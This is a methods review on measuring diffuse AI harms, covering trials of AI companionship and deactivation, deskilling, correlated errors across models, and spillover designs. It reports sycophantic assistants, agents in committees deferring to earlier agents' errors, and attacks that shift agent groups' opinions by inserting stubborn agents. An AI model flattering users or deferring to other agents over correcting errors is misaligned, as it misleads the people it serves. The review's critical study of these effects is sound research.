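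*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 28-day study with OpenAI that also had 981 participants and the same conversation types, so it is almost certainly the same trial. Daily conversations shifted people's preferences towards discussing personal issues with AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal. This is consistent with the shift in advice-seeking under sycophantic AI. But the preference isn't obviously harmful, since it might hurt a woman who stops confiding in her sister and be a relief for a man whose family mocks him.

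### Varying the dose and taking the assistants away

A trial can settle whether more of something causes more harm if the researchers, rather than the participants, decide how much each person gets. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) did this with a model's warmth. A steering vector is a pattern of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to strengthen a trait, or subtract to weaken it. The researchers used one to make five versions of an open model, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, professed feelings and sought friendship. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday. Another 1,506 people from the same pool had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

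People who used the friendship-seeking versions were about 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended than people who used the colder ones, and felt about 10 points better understood. Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit to psychological or social health after four weeks. People found the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging in the twentieth. A developer who judged the versions by first impressions would have overestimated how much people would like the friendly ones later. Attachment was strongest at moderate warmth, so a trial with only a cold version and a very warm one would have missed the strongest effect.

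In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or, as a comparison, one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group. That group also saw more people in person (0.18 SD) and reported more social support (0.10 SD), but their emotional state and general well-being didn't change significantly. Two weeks after the trial ended, they were still less lonely, by 0.16 SD.

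This trial is important for diffuse harms because about 84% of participants had used AI mainly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. In their written answers, some people said they had gone back to asking friends, relatives and colleagues the questions they would have put to an assistant. If this explains the result, no test of an assistant's replies could have detected the harm, because it arose when people stopped asking one another questions, as residents of the town do when they ask a chatbot how to clear a gutter instead of asking the man next door.

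These results call for caution, partly because the participants knew which group they were in, and people who suspect that AI isolates them may report feeling less isolated once they give it up. Self-reports and usage records also disagreed at the follow-up. The two-week group said they were using AI much less than the other group (0.43 SD), but data from the 326 people who shared their usage showed no significant difference. The trial also doesn't cover people who would refuse $40 a week to go without AI, and they may depend on it most.

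### Loss of skill

A study of the bookkeepers should measure how well they work with the assistant switched off. Several trials have measured something similar, but none has followed established professionals for years.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomized experiments on arithmetic and reading comprehension with 1,222 people. After 10 to 15 minutes with an AI assistant, those who lost access did worse and gave up more often than those who had never had it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews similar results. High-school students with unrestricted AI did better in mathematics practice but worse in a later unaided test, though a tutor that guided them instead of just giving answers largely prevented the worse test results. Programmers who used AI learned less about an unfamiliar code library.

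The review concludes that these results don't establish a lasting loss of skill. Someone who does badly a minute after losing an assistant may just be annoyed or out of rhythm. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) addresses this problem by allowing or forbidding AI in a first session and testing every student without it about a week later. But even a delayed test measures how well people learn something new, and the concern about the bookkeepers is that they would lose skills they already had.

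In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, people who asked for AI help did worse after the researchers removed it. A form of the marriage problem arises here too, because people who find puzzles hard are more likely to ask. The researchers also varied the cost of a request, and cheaper help led to more requests. If they set the cost at random, comparing everyone offered cheap help with everyone offered expensive help, whether or not they asked, would avoid the problem.

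The best-known evidence about an established skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found that after clinics introduced AI assistance, experienced doctors working without it detected adenomas in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) explains why other researchers dispute that this was a loss of skill. The patients seen before and after the introduction differed in ways that affect detection, the study included only 19 doctors, and it didn't report how long they spent looking. The number of adenomas per procedure and the detection of advanced growths also didn't fall significantly, though real deskilling should probably have reduced them.

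A stronger study would introduce the assistant at randomly chosen clinics first and at the others a year or two later. Throughout the study, every doctor would do some procedures without it. The same plan would work for accounting firms, with planted errors in place of adenomas.

### How many people a trial needs

The 16/*d*² rule follows from how much two group averages differ by chance. With *n* people in each group, the standard error of the difference is √(2/*n*) SD. A result is significant at the 5% level when it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of trials to reach significance, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors larger than that, or 2.80 standard errors. Setting *d* equal to 2.80 standard errors gives *n* = 2 × 2.80²/*d*², which is about 15.7/*d*².

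| People in each arm | Smallest difference the trial reliably detects |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.40 SD |
| 340 | 0.21 SD |
| 500 | 0.18 SD |
| 4,000 | 0.06 SD |
| 39,000 | 0.02 SD |

To detect the shift of 0.02 SD in the loneliness example, researchers would need 78,000 participants split between two arms. Paying them $80 each would alone cost more than $6 million.

The trial of sycophantic AI had about 340 people in each arm. At that size, a simple comparison reaches significance only if the observed difference is at least 0.15 SD, and the trial's main effects of 0.19 and 0.20 SD are close to that threshold. If the true effect were 0.10 SD, every significant result in the right direction would overstate it by at least half. A repeat of the trial would therefore probably find somewhat smaller effects.

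Surveying people repeatedly gives more precise estimates. The p-value that Zhao and colleagues report for loneliness implies a standard error of roughly 0.05 SD, while comparing the two groups once at the end would have given 0.08. Matching that gain with a single survey would have required two or three times as many people. Beyond a certain point, though, only adding participants improves precision, and the companies have enough users to do that. A firm with 100 million users could test each of two versions of an assistant with 40,000 volunteers at negligible cost. It would still need their consent, and it would have to measure an outcome that matters more to them than time spent in the app.

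### Simulated users

Having a second language model play the user is far cheaper than following real people. Researchers can run a thousand simulated conversations about a quarrel with a neighbour overnight, change the order in which the user reveals things, and insert a month's pause. They can also study conversations that would be wrong to try on a real person, such as a lonely 14-year-old talking to a companion chatbot.

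Such tests are good evidence about the assistant but poor evidence about the user. If the assistant agrees more firmly with the simulated user with each session, it may well do so with real people. But a model playing a lonely teenager draws on what people have written about lonely teenagers. If much of that writing describes growing dependence, the simulated teenager will grow dependent whether or not real ones do. Li and colleagues say that simulated distress, trust or dependence doesn't establish those outcomes in people. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues also cite evidence that simulations flatten and misrepresent marginalised groups, who may be the users an investigator most needs to understand.

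### Dropout and hidden subgroups

People don't drop out of long studies at random. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and contacted them again about a year later. Only 439 (37.1%) responded, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots. The paper links sustained companionship with chatbots to lower well-being, partly through less contact with people.

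Dropout can distort the results. Suppose 300 of 1,000 users feel worse after a year. If 60% of those 300 answer the second survey, because they have something to say, and only 30% of the others do, the researchers hear from 390 people, 46% of whom feel worse, when the true figure is 30%. The Character.AI researchers applied a statistical correction that estimates who was likely to return, but such corrections depend on assumptions about the people who didn't.

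Random assignment doesn't remove the problem if one group loses more people than the other. In the trial of giving up AI, 24% of the two-week group and 34% of the one-day group were missing from the follow-up survey. If the missing one-day participants were mostly people who had become less lonely, the lasting effect is smaller than it appears.

A harm to 5% of users can almost disappear in the average for everyone. Researchers who know in advance who is vulnerable can recruit only those people and run a much smaller trial. Searching for the harmed group afterwards is much less reliable, because ten independent comparisons at the usual 5% significance threshold have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

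Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues specified in advance which characteristics might make people more susceptible to sycophantic AI. In the three-week trial, they found no sign that it affected people more if they had weaker social networks, more agreeable personalities or greater prior trust in AI advice. This is mildly reassuring, but detecting a difference between two halves of a sample takes about four times as many people as detecting an effect of the same size in the whole sample, so the trial could have missed quite large differences.

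### Several assistants and changing models

A participant assigned to a neutral assistant can close the study's website and ask a flattering one the same question. If half of everyone's advice comes from such outside assistants, an effect of 0.20 SD might shrink to 0.10, and the trial would need four times as many people to detect it. People in a "no-AI" group may also use assistants the researchers didn't give them. Zhao and colleagues blocked more than thirty assistants to address this, so they varied each person's whole use of AI. They therefore can't tell which assistant, or which feature, was responsible for their result.

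Companies also replace their models while studies are running. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues avoided this by using one fixed version of GPT-4o from November 2024, but it was already more than a year old when they ran their experiments between January and April 2026. Researchers who want a result that still applies after the model is replaced can instead use whatever model is current and randomize whether it gets a particular instruction, such as to always ask how the other person might see the dispute.

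Kirk and colleagues' work suggests another solution. They scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for friendship-seeking and found that it rose by almost a point a year on a 10-point scale. The median 2025 model scored about the same as their own model when set a little over a quarter of the way from unaltered to warmest. If the relation between warmth and attachment holds across models, a tester can score next year's model in an afternoon and estimate its likely effect from the trial's results. Researchers would have to repeat the trial occasionally to check that the relation still holds.

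### Privacy

A year of conversations with a chatbot may contain a person's diagnoses, debts and doubts about a marriage. Companies hold the most complete records. The public collections that outsiders use come from people who volunteered their chats and may not be typical. Li and colleagues warn that looking for harmful patterns mustn't become an excuse for unlimited surveillance. They recommend collecting as little data as possible, with consent, and keeping it for a limited time.

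Researchers often don't need the content of conversations. Zhao and colleagues asked for the number of messages and the time spent, which was enough to check people's own accounts of their use. A study of the town might need only a label showing whether the chatbot took the user's side in each conversation about a dispute. A program on the user's own device could assign the labels, and the study could then delete the text. That would also protect the neighbour, who appears in forty conversations about his dog without having agreed to it.

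## Measuring many models together

A researcher who follows a borrower for a year can record that three lenders turned her down. Her history doesn't show whether she was unlucky three times or whether the lenders' models share a fault. To find out, the researcher needs all three lenders' decisions about the same group of applicants.

Suppose a million people who would repay a loan apply to each of three lenders, and each lender's model wrongly rejects 10% of them. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three lenders reject a given person is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000, so about 1,000 people can't borrow from any of them. If the three models make identical errors, 100,000 people can't. An audit of any one lender finds 100,000 wrong rejections in both cases.

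Whether identical errors are worse than independent ones depends on the consequences of a rejection. Someone who needs one loan loses an afternoon if one lender refuses and the next accepts, but she gets no loan if they all refuse. If a single refusal were enough to ruin her credit record, independent errors would do more damage, because about 271,000 people would get at least one wrong rejection, compared with 100,000 under identical errors.

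### The homogenization measure

Outcome homogenization means that the same people fail, or the same answers appear, across systems more often than chance would produce. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a way to measure it for people:

H = (share of people whom every system fails) ÷ (failure rate of system 1 × failure rate of system 2 × …)

The denominator is the share of people whom every system would fail if failures were independent. H is 1 when the observed share equals the denominator, above 1 when the systems all fail the same people more often than that, and 0 when they never all fail the same person. For the three lenders, H is 1 if their errors are independent and 0.1 ÷ 0.001 = 100 if their errors are identical.

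H can rise while the harm falls. If the lenders cut their error rates from 10% to 1% but still made identical errors, H would rise from 100 to 10,000, while the number of people who can't borrow would fall from 100,000 to 10,000. An investigator should therefore report the number of people harmed along with H.

A high H doesn't show that the lenders share anything, either. Suppose a tenth of the applicants have seasonal incomes, and each lender wrongly rejects 55% of them but only 5% of everyone else. Each lender's overall error rate is still 10%. Even if the lenders built their models separately and their errors are independent within each group, all three will wrongly reject the same 16,750 or so people, and H will be nearly 17, because seasonal incomes are hard to judge. An investigator can account for this by multiplying the lenders' failure rates within each group of similar applicants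 to get the expected number of shared rejections, then adding up the groups. Only an excess over 16,750 would point to a shared fault.

Grouping people can also hide homogenization. Bommasani and colleagues found little of it in US census data when they compared racial groups, but more when they looked at individuals. A fairness audit that compares average error rates by race could miss a person whom every system misclassifies.

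### Shared data and shared base models

Bommasani and colleagues expected systems with common components to fail the same people more often. They tested this on records of 1,000 German credit contracts. They trained one model to predict whether a loan was a good risk and another to predict whether its amount exceeded 2,000, first using the same sample of contracts for both models and then using separate samples of the same size.

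The error rates were almost the same in the two versions, but H was reliably higher when the models shared a sample. Someone who checked only accuracy could not have told the versions apart. With some exceptions, sharing data raised H in the other datasets too.

Sharing a base model had less predictable effects. The researchers trained models to recognise earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. They expected the most homogenization in models built on CLIP, a general-purpose image model, but found more in models they had trained from scratch. They guess that the models trained from scratch picked up quirks of the celebrity photographs, while CLIP had already learned from far more varied images. So an investigator can't assume that two companies building on the same model will fail the same customers.

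In 2023, Toups and colleagues studied commercial systems rather than laboratory models in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*. Across 11 datasets of text, images and speech, they found cases that every available system misclassified. When a system improved, the gains went mostly to people whom another system already classified correctly. Those systems predate most of today's language models, but the pattern shows how a system can improve without helping the people whom every system fails. For example, if a lender halved its errors by accepting more people, but all of them could already borrow from a competitor, the number who can't borrow anywhere would stay the same.

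### How a more accurate algorithm can lower welfare

Sharing an algorithm can make decisions worse overall even when the algorithm is better than what it replaces. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved this for a model in which two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm uses either its own manager's ranking of the candidates or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available. Welfare in this model is the total quality of the two people hired and doesn't include what happens to everyone else.

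A hypothetical example shows how the loss arises. Of three candidates, one is excellent and two are ordinary. Each manager ranks the excellent candidate first 60% of the time, and the algorithm does so 70% of the time. When a ranking puts an ordinary candidate first, the remaining two are in random order.

- If both firms use the algorithm, one of them hires her whenever it ranks her first (70%) or second (15%), which makes 85%.
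- If both firms rely on managers, the one who chooses first finds her 60% of the time. In the other 40% of cases, the second manager chooses between her and one ordinary candidate, and picks her 70% of the time. That adds 28%, which makes 88%.

The managers do better together because, when the first firm passes over the excellent candidate, the second firm's manager judges the remaining candidates independently, whereas a second firm using the algorithm takes the next name on the same faulty list. But if its rival uses the algorithm, a firm hires the excellent candidate 42.5% of the time with the algorithm and 40.5% with its manager, so neither firm gains by going back to its manager. If the algorithm ranked her first 80% of the time, sharing it would be better than using two managers, because one of the firms would hire her in 90% of cases.

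Kleinberg and Raghavan show that, however accurate managers are, some more accurate algorithm causes such a loss if two conditions hold. First, when two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's top candidate must be better on average than its second. Second, a firm that chooses second must do better on average when the firm ahead of it used a less accurate ranking.

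These conditions hold in some standard models of ranking errors but not in others. They always hold for three candidates if the errors follow a bell curve. Under the Plackett-Luce model, another common choice, sharing an algorithm has no effect on welfare beyond the effect of the algorithm's accuracy. With 15 candidates and errors that are more often extreme, a firm can do better by using the same algorithm as its rival than by relying on an equally accurate manager.

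The losses in the examples are also modest. With three candidates and bell-curve errors, Kleinberg and Raghavan found a case where welfare was about 4% lower. In an example with three firms, each firm's expected result fell from 0.552 to 0.551. The proof shows that such losses are possible, but real employers might rarely suffer them.

### Wrong answers that language models share

A firm that worries about errors in one language model might check its answers against another developer's model. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how independent such a check would be. They took models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

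| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if models chose wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM, run by Stanford | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models agreed on wrong answers more often when they came from the same company or had the same base architecture. More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. Someone who picks the two best models on a leaderboard may therefore find that their errors are less independent than expected.

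But the comparison with random choice exaggerates the problem. Two people who have never met may both say that Sydney is the capital of Australia, because it is the most tempting wrong answer. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't account for some wrong answers being closer to right than others. A fairer baseline would be how often two people who both miss a question choose the same wrong answer.

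Difficulty distorts counts of shared failures in the same way. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models got wrong. If each model had been wrong 80% of the time, independently of the others, only about three questions would have been missed by all 37. But models will also all miss a question that is very hard or has a mistake in its answer key. All 37 models chose the same wrong answer on some of the 160 questions, and an investigator should check the answer keys for those first.

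Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring. They had 20 language models rate 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions, then imagined firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, which gives an H of roughly 60. If all the firms used the same model, 75% would get no interview.

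An H of 60 may be less alarming than it looks, because a failure here is any rejection, including a correct one. If a fifth of the applicants lacked a required qualification, 20 careful recruiters would also reject that fifth every time. This part of the simulation doesn't separate unsuitable applicants from those the models misjudged.

Sharing a model also had benefits for applicants in the simulation. Kim and colleagues added the rule that each firm hires one person and each person takes one job. Under this rule, applicants who found work got jobs they liked more when all the firms used one model, because the top-ranked applicants received several offers and could choose. Sending 30 applications instead of one raised an applicant's chances about sevenfold when firms ranked applicants at random, but only about twofold when they used one model, so people who could apply to only a few firms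 were at less of a disadvantage with a shared model. But employers hired fewer of the best-qualified applicants when they all used one randomly chosen model. They did best with the latest models from different companies, which were more alike than a random selection but also more accurate.

Kim and colleagues point out that researchers can study shared errors using the results they already collect for single models, since every model answers the same benchmark questions. The existing tests would be enough if leaderboards published how much the models' errors overlap as well as each model's score.

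### Similar answers to open questions

A request for a story or a slogan has no wrong answer, but answers that are good individually can still make the whole collection less varied. Doshi and Hauser showed this in a 2024 paper, *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content*. They had roughly 300 people write very short stories with no AI help, one idea from a language model, or up to five. On average, other people rated the stories written with AI ideas more highly, and the less creative writers gained the most. But these stories were also more similar to each other.

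The unaided writers are a good baseline because they did the same task and Doshi and Hauser assigned people to the groups at random. But all the AI-generated ideas came from a single model, so the experiment didn't test whether writers could keep their variety by using different models.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) suggest that different models give similar answers to open-ended requests. They took 100 such requests from real chatbot conversations and collected 50 answers to each from each of 25 models. They compared the answers using sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 means that two lists point in exactly the same direction. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, models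 from DeepSeek and OpenAI both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

For comparison, Jiang and colleagues paired answers at random from all the requests, which gave similarities of 0.1 to 0.2. But answers to the same request should score higher than that anyway, since any two descriptions of an iPhone case will mention phones and cases. Jiang and colleagues call the random pairs a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

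Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, made a stricter comparison using pairs of answers that responded to the same request but expressed different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs had a similarity above 0.8, the paper's threshold for convergence. The same-request pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* exceeded that threshold two to three times as often, so answering the same request explains only part of the similarity.

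The two teams also disagree about the best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the answers in two dimensions and saw two main groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the exercise with 15 newer models. Of their 750 answers, 80.5% compared time to a river and 13.6% to a weaver, while sculptors and pickpockets were each more common than weavers. (Some answers offered several metaphors.) They also found that answers about time were among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. They are right that the answers don't form two groups, but most of the answers still used the same metaphor.

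Neither study measured how similar people's answers to these requests would be. The most direct support for the worry comes from Wenger and Kenett (2025), which, according to Kim and colleagues, compared people with language models on creative tasks and found that the models' answers resembled one another much more than people's did.

The results also depend on how researchers prompt and sample the models. Schaeffer and colleagues could reliably increase variety by changing the prompt. Jiang and colleagues tried a method of sampling words intended to make answers more varied, but 61% of pairs of answers from the same model still had a similarity above 0.8. Both studies sent every model the same prompts, whereas people add their own details, such as facts about the couple when they ask for a wedding speech. Answers in daily use are therefore probably more varied than in these studies, and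 only a study of published text can show whether writing has become more alike.

### Chains of components

The lenders' models don't use one another's output, so their errors coincide only because of how developers built them or because some cases are hard. When one system uses another's output, it can also turn a minor error into a serious one.

*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a company chatbot that supports employees' mental health. An employee who is only having a bad afternoon writes that he feels overwhelmed. A database adds his recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the combined text as a crisis. A language model then writes a reply suited to a crisis, and the company ends up with a formal report about him.

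Neumann and Singh call this a cascade, and argue that audits should examine the connections between components as well as the components themselves. They also point out that different organisations usually control the parts, so the company that supplies the classifier may never learn what the database added. Their argument is conceptual and includes no experiment. The chatbot example is ambiguous, because the classifier might have labelled the employee's message a crisis even without the database. That would be a fault in one component, and a test of the classifier alone could find it.

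An auditor can test whether a classifier's false alarms come from combining it with a database by sending the same 1,000 messages through the system with the database on and off. If the classifier raises 10 false alarms without the database and 120 with it, the combination causes most of them. The auditor would then have to repeat the test with a different classifier, since a better one might not flag the extra messages.

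### Committees of agents

Some companies have several AI agents discuss a decision. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (Bajaj, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studies how such a group's decisions depend on its interaction topology, which is which agents see which others' output, in what order, and how the system combines their views. Four agents played a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate, and assessed 5,760 invented credit applications. In one arrangement, the agents spoke in turn and the last one decided, and the researchers tried all 24 possible orders. In the other, the agents judged separately and another agent combined their views.

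When the agents spoke in turn, the order affected how many applicants got credit. Approval rates were lowest with the risk manager first and highest with the data scientist first, even though the agents and the applications were the same. The paper is inconsistent about the size of the effect. For the smallest model, it gives a range of 67% to above 95% in one passage and a spread of 59 percentage points in another. For large models, it reports spreads of both 14 points and more than 21.

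Wording mattered too. When an agent called a risk "slightly elevated but acceptable", risk managers later in the process tended to treat this as a warning, and denials were 23% higher than with neutral wording of the same data. A reviewer who read only the first agent's comment would probably approve of its caution.

Bajaj and colleagues also report that agents running on large models agreed with one another more than 99.9% of the time and corrected almost none of the errors made earlier in the chain. Agents running on small models agreed about 90% of the time and corrected about 20% of earlier errors. They conclude that later agents defer to earlier ones. The low correction rate supports this, but high agreement alone doesn't, because competent agents may all judge an easy application correctly. The baseline for agreement should be how often the same agents agree when each judges the application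 alone.

The claim that safety depends on topology and not on the model is too strong. When the agents judged separately, a committee running on a small Llama model approved about 98% of applications, including 95% of those from people with low credit scores. With a much larger Llama model, the same arrangement approved 75% of applicants with low scores and 90% of those with high scores. The arrangement and the model both mattered, so an evaluator has to test the two together. All four models in the experiments are old, and newer ones may defer less or more.

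### Groups that settle on the view their members lean against

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) presents the broadest argument against relying on tests of single models. Großmann argues that alignment "does not compose", meaning that agents can each behave as intended and still form a group that doesn't, and that a well-behaved group can still do damage once it deals with people and institutions. Developers would therefore have to establish alignment again at every level. Großmann cites several experiments with groups of agents, but acknowledges that none of them showed the agents to be perfectly aligned before they interacted.

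In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues tested nine language models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions, on topics from immigration policy to cats and dogs. In a typical run, 50 agents, all copies of one model, each started with an opinion. At each step, the program picked one agent at random, showed it a list of the others' opinions, and asked it to choose one to support. The agents had no memory and gave no reasons.

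With Google's Gemma 3 27B, groups that started evenly divided between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" settled on self-identification. When 35 of the 50 agents started with biological sex classification, some groups settled on one view and some on the other. When 45 did, nearly every group settled on biological sex classification, despite the model's leaning toward self-identification. This didn't happen with every topic or model. Gemma groups always returned to renewable energy over fossil fuels, and groups of Llama 3.1 8B always returned to gender self-identification.

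De Marzo and colleagues found that one formula fits almost all the models and topics. Let *m* be the number of agents with opinion A minus the number with opinion B, divided by the size of the group. The chance that the next agent chooses A is:

P = ½ [1 + tanh(β(*m* + *h*))]

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, β is how strongly the model follows the majority, and *h* is the model's own leaning towards A. Suppose β is 2 and *h* is 0.2. In an evenly divided group, an agent chooses A 69% of the time. If 45 of the 50 agents support B, *m* is −0.8 and the agent chooses A only 8% of the time. The group then stays at around 94% support for B, although every agent leans towards A.

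The theory also predicts when a group can get stuck like this. β must be above 1, and the size of *h* must be below √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β), where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For a β of 2, the limit is about 0.27. The share of opinion pairs within the limit was more than 60% for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a small Gemini model and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. De Marzo and colleagues started groups with 95% of members holding the opinion the model leaned against, and the formula correctly separated the groups that got stuck from those that recovered.

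An attacker could shift a group's opinion by temporarily adding agents that never change theirs. In one experiment, researchers added 35 agents that always supported "biological sex classification" to a group of 50 and later removed them. The original group kept its new opinion. In some cases, adding less than a tenth as many agents as were in the original group was enough.

In this experiment, "misaligned" means only that a group settles on the opinion it wouldn't choose from an even start. That opinion could be harmless, such as preferring dogs to cats. The agents also had only each other's opinions to go on, so following the majority was one of the few sensible things they could do. Agents that could look up evidence might behave differently.

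The experiment is weaker evidence against testing single models than De Marzo and colleagues suggest. They say that each agent passes standard safety tests alone and that the problem appears only in groups. But the formula describes how one agent responds to a list of opinions, and a tester can make up that list. The tester could therefore measure β and *h* with a single model in an afternoon and predict whether a group of its copies would get stuck. Existing tests miss the problem because they leave out the other agents' opinions, and adding those to the prompt may be enough to detect it. This would work less well for groups that mix several models or exchange arguments, because a tester can't easily make up what the others would say.

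Newer models may also need different formulas. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) reports that when agents heard from everyone, disagreement fell in groups of every model, but by very different amounts. The formula that best described gpt-5.6-sol and claude-opus-5 has agents move towards the others but stay partly anchored to their first opinion, while the best one for claude-sonnet-5 has opinions move towards an extreme. A result for one model is therefore a poor guide to another, even one from the same company.

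### Choosing a baseline

The right comparison depends on the kind of similarity an investigator is studying.

| Suspected problem | What to compare it with | What the comparison rules out |
|---|---|---|
| The same people fail everywhere | Failure rates multiplied within groups of similar people | Cases that are hard for any system |
| A shared algorithm leads to worse hiring | The combined quality of hires when each firm judges separately | Gains or losses from a change in the applicants |
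| Models share wrong answers | People who miss the same questions | Wrong answers that tempt everyone |
| Open-ended answers are too alike | Answers from people who get the same request and work alone | Similarity that the request makes unavoidable |
| A chain of components adds errors | The same inputs with one component switched off or replaced | A fault in a single component |
| Agents follow one another | The same agents answering alone | Opinions they would hold anyway |

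Running one model twice also helps. If two developers' models agree with each other as often as one model agrees with itself, a second opinion from the other developer adds almost nothing. The investigator should use customers' prompts and settings, because a model set to choose its most likely words repeats itself far more than one set to vary them.

Even a fair laboratory comparison doesn't show whether models cause harm in use. Three lending models may make identical errors without shutting anyone out of credit if only one is on the market, or if loan officers overrule them. To measure the harm, an investigator needs to match real decisions about the same people across companies. Each lender normally has only its own decisions, and it can't tell which rejections were wrong, because people who don't get a loan can't show whether they would have repaid it.

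A regulator could partly avoid this problem by having all three lenders assess the same 1,000 past borrowers who repaid their loans. If each lender wrongly rejected 10% of them, all three would reject about one borrower if their errors were independent and about 100 if their errors were identical. Because each of these borrowers once got a loan, the test would probably understate how many people can't borrow anywhere.

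## Measuring effects on institutions and whole populations

A regulator's test on past borrowers covers only people who have dealt with a lender. Many diffuse harms would also reach people who have no dealings with AI. Residents of the town who have never opened a chatbot may trust their neighbours less because those neighbours have stopped calling. When one person's AI use affects someone else, the effect is called a spillover, or interference in statistics.

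Suppose researchers score trust in neighbours from 0 to 100 in two kinds of town that were alike before chatbots arrived:

| | Chatbot users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| High-use towns | 48 | 50 |
| Low-use towns | Too few to measure | 60 |

The researchers run a trial in a high-use town. They choose residents at random, have half of them use a chatbot and the other half go without, and find that the users score 2 points lower. Non-users in this town also score 10 points lower than non-users in a low-use town, so a chatbot user has lost 12 points in total. The trial detects only the 2-point difference between its groups because people in both groups have lost the other 10. Recruiting 100,000 people would make the 2-point estimate more precise but would not reveal the 10-point loss.

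### Direct, spillover and total effects

Vaccine researchers have the same problem in a happier form, since a vaccinated child also protects the classmates who sit nearby. Hudgens and Halloran defined the relevant effects in 2008, and *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* sets them out for a trial with many separate groups of people. In the towns, they are:

- **Direct effect:** users compared with non-users in the same high-use town, or 48 − 50 = −2.
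- **Spillover (indirect) effect:** non-users in high-use towns compared with non-users in low-use towns, or 50 − 60 = −10.
- **Total effect:** users in high-use towns compared with non-users in low-use towns, or 48 − 60 = −12. This is the sum of the direct and spillover effects.
- **Overall effect:** everyone in high-use towns compared with everyone in low-use towns. If 80% of people in high-use towns use chatbots, the average there is 48.4. The average in low-use towns is close to 60, so the overall effect is about −11.6.

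A council would probably care most about the overall effect, because it covers all residents. A resident deciding whether to give up her chatbot would care about the direct effect, since her decision alone won't bring the neighbours back.

The direct effect can also change as more people use AI. The first applicant to write cover letters with an AI assistant may get more interviews. Once everyone uses one, applicants may need it just to keep up. A trial result that is accurate at one level of use can therefore be wrong at another.

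### Randomizing whole towns

To estimate all four effects, researchers can randomize twice, first assigning each town to high or low use and then choosing which residents of each town get the chatbot. *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change* describes a health programme in Honduras that used this design. Researchers randomly assigned each village a dosage of the programme and then randomly chose households to receive it. Untreated households in treated villages provided the evidence of spillover.

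The Honduran researchers assumed that people could influence others in their own village but not in other villages, an assumption statisticians call partial interference. It is less safe for chatbots. If people in a high-use town also stop calling their friends elsewhere, trust may fall in the low-use towns too, in which case researchers would underestimate the spillover. The design may not work at all if each person's group consists of their own friends, because such groups can overlap, as *Methods for Assessing Spillover in Network-Based Studies of HIV/AIDS Prevention* points out.

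Randomizing towns also takes many towns, because people in the same town tend to resemble each other. Suppose 2% of the variation in trust is between towns and the rest is between people in the same town. Interviewing *m* people in one town gives as much information as interviewing *m*/(1 + 0.02(*m* − 1)) people who all live in different towns. For 1,000 interviews, the equivalent is about 48 people, and it never exceeds 50 however many people are interviewed. With ten towns in each group, the researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 0.18 SD or more, even if they interviewed every resident. To detect a difference of 0.09 SD, they would need about 40 towns in each group.

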